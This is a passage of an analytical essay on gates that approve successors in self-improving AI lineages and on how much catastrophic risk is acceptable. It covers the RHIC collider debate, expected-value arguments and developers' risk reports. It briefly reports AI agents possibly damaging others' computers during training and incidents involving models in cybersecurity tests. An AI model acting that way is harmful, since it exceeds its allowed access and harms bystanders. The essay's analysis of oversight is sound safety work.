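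Suppose $u_n=0.02/n$. Over a million proposals, a gate with a constant false-acceptance rate of about 3.5% keeps the total risk to 0.01. With a separation of 1, it accepts about 21% of safe proposals, or more than 200,000, instead of 2. In an endless lineage, a constant rate would eventually push the total risk over the budget, but a rate that falls like $1/\ln^2 n$ would not. The gate would still accept infinitely many safe proposals, because its $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is at least $\delta_n$, the value for accepting at random, and the sum of $1/\ln^2 n$ is infinite.

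This requires the proposer to become safer as the lineage becomes more capable. Christiano's corrigible agents might do that, but a proposer that searches for useful changes might not. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, nearly every move from a safe program to an unsafe one also made the program more efficient. A more capable proposer could also make unsafe successors that look more like safe ones. This would reduce the separation between them, so the gate would accept fewer safe proposals at the same $\delta_n$. The developer also needs evidence that $u_n$ is falling.

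### Collecting more evidence

Scrivens's gate has equally informative features for every proposal, but a developer can often collect more evidence when the allowance is small. Averaging $m$ independent scores, each with a separation of 1, gives a separation of $\sqrt m$. With 36 scores the separation is 6, and a gate with $\delta=10^{-8}$ accepts about 65% of safe proposals, compared with two in a million with a single score. The number of scores needed grows only logarithmically in $1/\delta$.

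Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for their statistical test, which installs a candidate only if fresh evidence shows that it is better than the incumbent. Let $B$ be the total risk budget and $\alpha_k$ the part of it for test $k$. They make two assumptions:

- Test $k$ would accept with chance at most $\alpha_k$ if the candidate were no better than the incumbent.
- No possible set of results is more than $C$ times as likely with the actual candidate as it would be in that case, where $C$ is the same for every test.

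The chance of acceptance in test $k$ is then at most $C\alpha_k$, so the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is at most $CB$. With probability one, the acceptances eventually stop.

The second assumption holds, for instance, if each test has at most $N$ independent results, each a win or a loss. Then $C$ can be $2^N$. If $N=10$, a candidate no better than the incumbent could have about a one in 1,000 chance of winning all ten comparisons by luck. If the allowance for the $k$th test is $0.05/(k(k+1))$, it is smaller than this chance from the seventh test onwards, so even ten wins are not enough to accept the candidate unless the test sometimes accepts at random.

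Wu and colleagues capped each test at 512 results. With that cap, a perfect record would be enough to pass until about test $10^{76}$, so they say the bound is useless for predicting when a real system will stop. In their simulations, small improvements became hard to detect much sooner. By the fortieth test, a candidate with a true gain of 0.10 had only a 1% chance of passing.

The limit disappears if tests can grow, and they may only need to grow slowly. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simple test of the average. Under that formula, the test needs about 3,700 cases at the tenth attempt and fewer than 10,000 at the millionth to accept a candidate with a gain of 0.10 at least 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues also mention reusing evidence between tests, if the developer can justify it.

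This makes continued improvement feasible if the tests can detect the relevant difference. Ordinary test cases can reveal a gain of 0.10 in an average score, but ruling out a flaw that causes one failure in a billion uses still takes billions of trials.

### One test set for every generation

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show how a lineage can reuse one set of test cases without dividing a risk budget among its generations. Before looking at the data, the developer fixes a family of predictors and accepts only successors from that family. The family's capacity, $K$, is the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. With $n$ independent test cases, the measured error rates of *all* the members are then accurate to within about

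$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/q)}{n}},$$

up to a constant factor, except with probability $q$. Suppose $K=100$, $q=0.01$ and there are a million test cases. Leaving out the constant, every measured error rate is then within about 1 percentage point of the truth.

The gate accepts a successor only if its measured error rate is lower than the incumbent's by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$, where $\tau$ is an extra margin. Unless the 1% failure occurs, every accepted successor's true error rate is lower than the incumbent's by at least $\tau$. Like the chance of false axioms, the 1% is a single risk for the whole lineage, however many successors there are, because the accuracy claim covers every member of the family at once.

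Improvement can't go on forever, though, since the family has a best achievable error rate. Wang and colleagues point out that the number of accepted changes is at most the distance from the starting error rate to the best one, divided by $\tau$. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best in the family is 10% and $\tau$ is 1 percentage point, the lineage can improve at most 20 times. To go further, the developer has to choose a smaller margin or a larger family. Choosing a larger family after seeing the results generally requires new test data, which adds another chance of error.

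Removing the limit on capacity also removes the guarantee. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and can keep raising the polynomial's degree. A high enough degree can match any finite set of labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent has learned anything. They prove that a fixed number of examples can be enough to learn well on every data distribution only if the capacity of everything the agent might become is bounded.

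An agent beyond the limit won't necessarily fail. Wang and colleagues note that large neural networks often do much better than such worst-case results predict. Their theorem also concerns average error on examples drawn from one fixed distribution, and an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

### Less room for improvement

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds up the gains instead of counting acceptances. A harness is the prompts, code and tools around a language model, and here the agent rewrites its harness while the model stays the same. Before accepting each change, a gate calculates a guaranteed gain in average score. If the error chances of all the steps total at most 1%, then with probability at least 99%, the lineage has gained at least the sum of the guaranteed amounts.

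The gate compares what a change gains on tasks that the agent was failing with what it might lose on the others. It allows scores on those other tasks to shift by up to some average amount, $d$, and counts the whole shift as a possible loss. Once the agent's success rate is high enough, the gate therefore can't validate any change, even one that fixes every failure and breaks nothing. Suppose every task ends in success or failure, $d$ is 5 points, and measurement error takes away another 2 points. An agent that succeeds on 93.3% of tasks could gain at most 6.7 points by fixing every failure. The possible loss is 5% of 93.3 points, or about 4.7, and adding the measurement error brings the total to 6.7. At any higher success rate, the largest possible gain is smaller than the total subtracted from it.

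The ceiling comes from the rule rather than the agent. Cai and colleagues give a second rule that uses each candidate's measured losses instead of assuming the worst, and it can validate improvements beyond the ceiling. But the number of test runs needed still rises as the agent nears a perfect score. If its average score is $u$ below perfect, any reliable procedure needs a number of runs that grows at least like $1/u$ in the worst case. In the example Cai and colleagues analyse, their method uses several kinds of samples, in numbers that grow roughly like $1/u^2$.

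They tested a version of the first kind of gate that evaluates several candidates at once on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. A language model produced 288 candidate harness changes. In repeated runs on separate problems, 95 of them met a target for improving results on failed tasks without changing the others too much, though meeting this target didn't guarantee an overall gain. The gate, with 48 validation problems for each group of candidates, approved only two of the 288. One rejected candidate had an estimated gain of 14.6 points from failed tasks, but the lower confidence bound on that gain was 3.8, below the required 5. Later runs showed, with 95% confidence, that this candidate's overall gain was at least 5.6 points on the separate problems, so the gate had rejected a real improvement because there was too little evidence.

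Better tests would not help a lineage that stops producing good candidates. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the gate rightly accepts a first change that improves the agent, but the new agent has no chance of generating another change that qualifies. The gate compares only the two agents' scores, so it can't detect that the successor can no longer improve.

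## Whether a small chance of catastrophe is acceptable

The commenter who proposed the $\varepsilon_n$ thought that many people might accept a provably low but nonzero chance of doom. This is a plausible prediction about people, but it leaves open how low the chance must be, over what period, compared with what alternative, and who may accept it on everyone else's behalf. Two people who both call 1% acceptable can therefore still disagree about whether to launch a lineage.

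### One percent of what

A 1% risk budget for a lineage covers all its generations together. If each generation instead adds a new 1% risk, the lineage has about even odds of failing within 69 generations.

The world may also contain many lineages. Suppose twenty developers each start one, and each lineage has a 1% chance of ever failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

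$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%.$$

If twenty lineages each use a 1% risk budget and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%. If a single failure is enough to kill everyone, that 18% is what matters to the public, even though every developer has kept to its own budget. Holding the total to 1% would require a budget of about 0.05% per lineage. If all twenty share a flaw that makes them fail together, the total could be as low as 1%, and by the union bound it can't exceed 20% however the failures are related. When a developer gives a partner a copy of its best system and the partner improves it separately, one lineage becomes two.

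Lowering $\varepsilon_n$ later can't recover risk that a lineage has already taken. If the first successor has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that the lineage ever fails is

$$1-0.95\prod_{n\ge2}(1-\varepsilon_n)\;\ge\;5\%,$$

even if every later successor is perfect. A developer whose first successor turned out to be safe may feel that the 5% no longer counts. For the next decision that is right, because only future risk can still be avoided. But a developer who allows the lineage a fresh 1% after each success is really accepting 1% per generation. Surviving may be evidence that a feared flaw was never there, which could justify a lower estimate for later generations. It doesn't change the gamble that people faced at the time.

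### Weighing the risk against the benefits

Expected-value reasoning sets no fixed limit on the risk. Let $V$ be the value of a successful launch and $W$ the value of the best alternative, and count a catastrophe as zero. Launching with a chance of catastrophe $p$ is then better on average if

$$(1-p)V>W,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<1-\frac{W}{V}.$$

The answer depends heavily on whose lives are counted in $V$ and $W$. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted all the people who could ever live if civilization spread through space. Delaying that spread by a few decades would lose only a minute share of those lives, because galaxies last for billions of years, while extinction would lose them all. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. On this view, even a very small risk is too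 high if waiting would make it smaller. But if a war or pandemic has a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year, and a safe AI would prevent it, another year's work has to cut the AI's risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reached a very different result by counting only people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. Everyone alive today will die without a great advance in medicine, which a superintelligence might provide. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that if anyone builds such a system, everyone dies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

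A simplified example shows how large a risk this argument can justify. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live, and a safe superintelligence would give her 400. If her only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases her life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills her immediately is below 90%.

But she could also wait. Suppose the risk today is 20%, and about 1% of people die each year. Ignoring the value of the year itself, waiting a year is better for the average person if it brings the risk below about 19.2%, because $0.99\times0.808\approx0.8$. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then justifies about fifteen months of delay, compared with ten million years in *Astronomical Waste*.

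Bostrom's models are much more detailed, and account for progress in safety research, the quality of later life and a preference for earlier benefits. He found that even high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Under many of his settings, the best course is to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full deployment. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and Bostrom cautions that these and other factors would matter to an overall judgement. One reader objected that he hardly examined how likely ordinary medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. If that is likely, people alive today lose much less by waiting.

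The economist Charles Jones weighed extinction against economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can use it for as long as it likes and then stop, which ends both the growth and the risk. Let $u(c)$ be the value of a year of life at consumption $c$, and $u'(c)$ the value of a little extra consumption. One more year of AI adds about $0.10\,c\,u'(c)$ to every later year, but puts the whole of $u(c)$ in every later year at a 1% risk. Going on is therefore worthwhile while

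$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}<\frac{0.10}{0.01}=10.$$

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Jones starts it at 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

How fast the left-hand side rises depends on the shape of $u$. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the left-hand side is $6+\ln c$, with $c$ starting at 1. It reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown about 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a relative risk aversion of 2), society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would make them live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

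The advantage of this kind of reasoning over a simple limit on risk is that it counts the people who would die while everyone waits. But in Jones's example, a reasonable disagreement about the value of money changes the acceptable risk by a factor of eight. The calculation also takes the 1% as known, so a developer can't justify the conclusion without justifying that number.

### Setting a ceiling in advance

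The alternative is to set a maximum risk before anyone knows whether a particular system will meet it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examined how other industries do this. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity. The paper found that AI companies instead seemed to use capability thresholds, which concern what a system can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

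A developer can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating each system's risk and stopping if it is too high, or indirectly, to decide which capabilities call for which safeguards. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to use directly. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help set them. They also argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much.

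A ceiling on risk agreed beforehand is also harder to argue away. Someone who wants to go ahead can nearly always defend a risk by predicting a larger benefit, but the prediction doesn't change the ceiling. The drawback is that a ceiling can forbid a risk worth taking, including one smaller than the risk of waiting.

Somebody still has to choose what chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have cancelled the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. The fear was that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for the figure. The physicists' analysis gave strong reasons to think the reaction impossible, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through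 an intermediary that Compton had probably made the number up.

### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. When people asked whether it might create a black hole, the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), he called a disaster "not plausible", but his mention of strangelets seems to have started a different scare.

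A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of particles called strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing perhaps until it had consumed the Earth. Four physicists, including Wilczek, reviewed the danger and reported in September 1999 that there was no reason to delay. They were not in a neutral position, since a delay could have helped CERN, the rival European laboratory, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out.

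The revised version of Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, makes two kinds of argument, one of them theoretical. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, those lumps to be negatively charged, and the collider to produce them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely.

The other argument is that fast nuclei from space have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that there have been about $10^{28}$ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. To get a limit for RHIC, they had to make assumptions about how strangelets form and whether they would survive being slowed down in the Moon.

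Under the most pessimistic of these assumptions in the original report, if RHIC were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon should have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets by now, and its chance of surviving would have been about $e^{-10{,}000}$. But if RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon should have met only one, and it would have survived with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is compatible with a one in 10,000 chance of one. The standard used earlier for clean trials requires an expected count of three, which would put the 95% limit at 3 in 10,000.

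The original report described this as "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspects that its authors had mixed up the two calculations. A separate study by Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz used the rate at which stars explode in place of the Moon. These are some of the resulting bounds for ten years of running, with the number of deaths to expect, on average, if the true risk were at the bound and the world had six billion people:

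| Bound | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, original report, most pessimistic | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Moon, revised report, most pessimistic | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, revised report, most optimistic | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |

Dar and colleagues called their main bound "safe and stringent" and said it meant RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent points out that this doesn't follow. Over 500 million years, or 50 million decades, a chance of 2 in 100 million per decade adds up to 1, so the bound doesn't rule out a better-than-even chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth in that time.

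Kent mainly objected to the idea that 2 in 100 million is obviously small enough. He assumed that killing many people at once is at least as bad, per person, as killing one. It follows that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 for certain. No government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, whatever physicists learned from it. According to Kent, De Rujula thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But a calculation that ignores the number of victims would treat the death of everyone as no worse than the death of one person.

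Kent then derived a ceiling from British policy on nuclear waste:

1. The policy required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million per year.
2. A typical accident of this kind would kill about five people, so the expected number of deaths is about 0.000005 per year.
3. Dividing by six billion gives a limit of roughly $10^{-15}$ per year for killing everyone.
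4. If future lives count equally, and ten billion people could live at any one time for the next billion years, extinction would cost about $10^{17}$ lives. That lowers the limit to about $10^{-22}$ per year.

Kent wanted the risk to be far below these limits. The main bound of Dar and colleagues, spread over ten years, is about two million times the first limit.

Several people suggested to Kent that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural ones. An asteroid big enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so they proposed a limit of about one in a billion per year. The main bound, two in a billion, narrowly fails even this test. Kent also rejected the reasoning behind the test, because the fact that nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years wouldn't excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year.

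Kent didn't claim that RHIC was dangerous. An upper limit on a risk isn't an estimate of it, and he thought the true risk might well be zero. After he criticized the report, a revised version removed the reassuring remarks, left open what risk would be acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent considered this scientifically adequate, but he understood that the government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

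The theoretical arguments may be good enough, but they couldn't show the risk is below $10^{-15}$ a year unless the chance of a dangerous mistake in them was also that small. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when the catastrophe is global. No safety argument for a line of AI systems could therefore show that the risk is below his ceilings. When charged with being unrealistic, he suggested that more theoretical work and cautious early experiments could have greatly lowered the RHIC bounds, and that people should reconsider the ceilings only if they proved impossible to apply.

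The objection from benefits is more serious for AI than it was for RHIC. Kent partly accepted it, but pointed out that a large benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible. RHIC's defenders had called the risk negligible, so they never had to say what the experiment was worth. If an AI might save billions of lives, as Bostrom supposes, a risk ceiling taken from nuclear waste policy is much too strict. Developers who make that argument would have to say openly how large a risk they are taking and why.

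### People who have not agreed

Launching a dangerous lineage of AI systems imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. This is the strongest argument for requiring consent, and it applies even if the expected-value calculation is right. A patient can choose risky surgery for herself, but a surgeon may not operate on everyone in a city without their consent, even if they would live longer on average.

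The calculation also leaves out conflicts between people, even when each cares only about their own survival. Suppose again that a safe superintelligence would let anyone live another 400 years, and that waiting 20 years would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%. Launching now gives each person an average of 320 years. A woman of 80 would probably die during the wait, so launching now is far better for her. A boy of ten has about a 99% chance of living through the wait, so he does better by waiting, which gives him an average of about 376 years from the launch.

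Nobody can apply the requirement strictly, because one person's refusal would then stop every flight over a populated area. People accept such risks partly because the risks are small, nearly everyone benefits from the activity, and the operator has to compensate victims, though compensation is no help with extinction. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction about damage that AI agents might do to other people's computers during training. He could accept some expected damage if OpenAI could pay for it and did, but he thinks unlimited damage could be very different.

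Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it, since some will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Refusing to launch therefore needs a justification too. It may still be easier to justify than launching, because a patient can't usually demand a treatment that would endanger strangers.

A more practical version of the view requires a fair collective decision instead of everyone's individual consent. OpenAI has endorsed something like this, writing in a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* that whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". A vote in one country would still leave out people elsewhere and everyone not yet born. It also wouldn't settle how low the risk should be, since voters would have to weigh the same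 benefits and uncertain probabilities.

### How developers describe the risk

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly describe the risk from their own systems in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) gives the company's overall assessment that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". That sentence gives no probability or time period. Three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests.

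One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, which it grades as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion only if they are sufficiently independent, and readers can't check how the claims combine when the grades are words instead of numbers.

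Risk ratings such as "low" also can't be added up across successive models. "Low" could mean a new risk with each model or the same doubt about Anthropic's methods each time, and a developer that wanted to keep a risk budget would have to specify which.

In November, Anthropic again rated the risk as "low" for its next model, Mythos 5.2, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He tentatively agreed, but complained that Anthropic's judgements about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold are ultimately "a function of vibes". His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, questioned the August report's methods but also judged the risk to be low.

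In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not what happens when people use the model.

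Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's approval of training runs is meant to work. After the training team makes its case, another employee looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Kent had recommended much the same division of labour for large disasters, with one team arguing for safety and another against, but he also wanted people with no stake in the experiment to take part. OpenAI's reviewers and veto-holders all work for OpenAI, although auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the case.

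None of the guidelines that Mowshowitz lists sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. A veto or a review can stop a dangerous model without anyone calculating a probability, and OpenAI did hold back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But under this standard, reviewers who disagree about what is sufficient have no numerical threshold to refer to.

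InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want society to set shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some kinds of improvement, such as gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

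A capability threshold also works only if the developer notices that a system is about to cross it. In October, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe its risks to investors. Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) reports that the company admitted it measures the pace of its own development with lagging indicators, so it might recognize a significant acceleration only after it had happened. By then, Anthropic could have built and used a system that should have triggered stronger safeguards, and adding them afterwards would reduce only the remaining risk.
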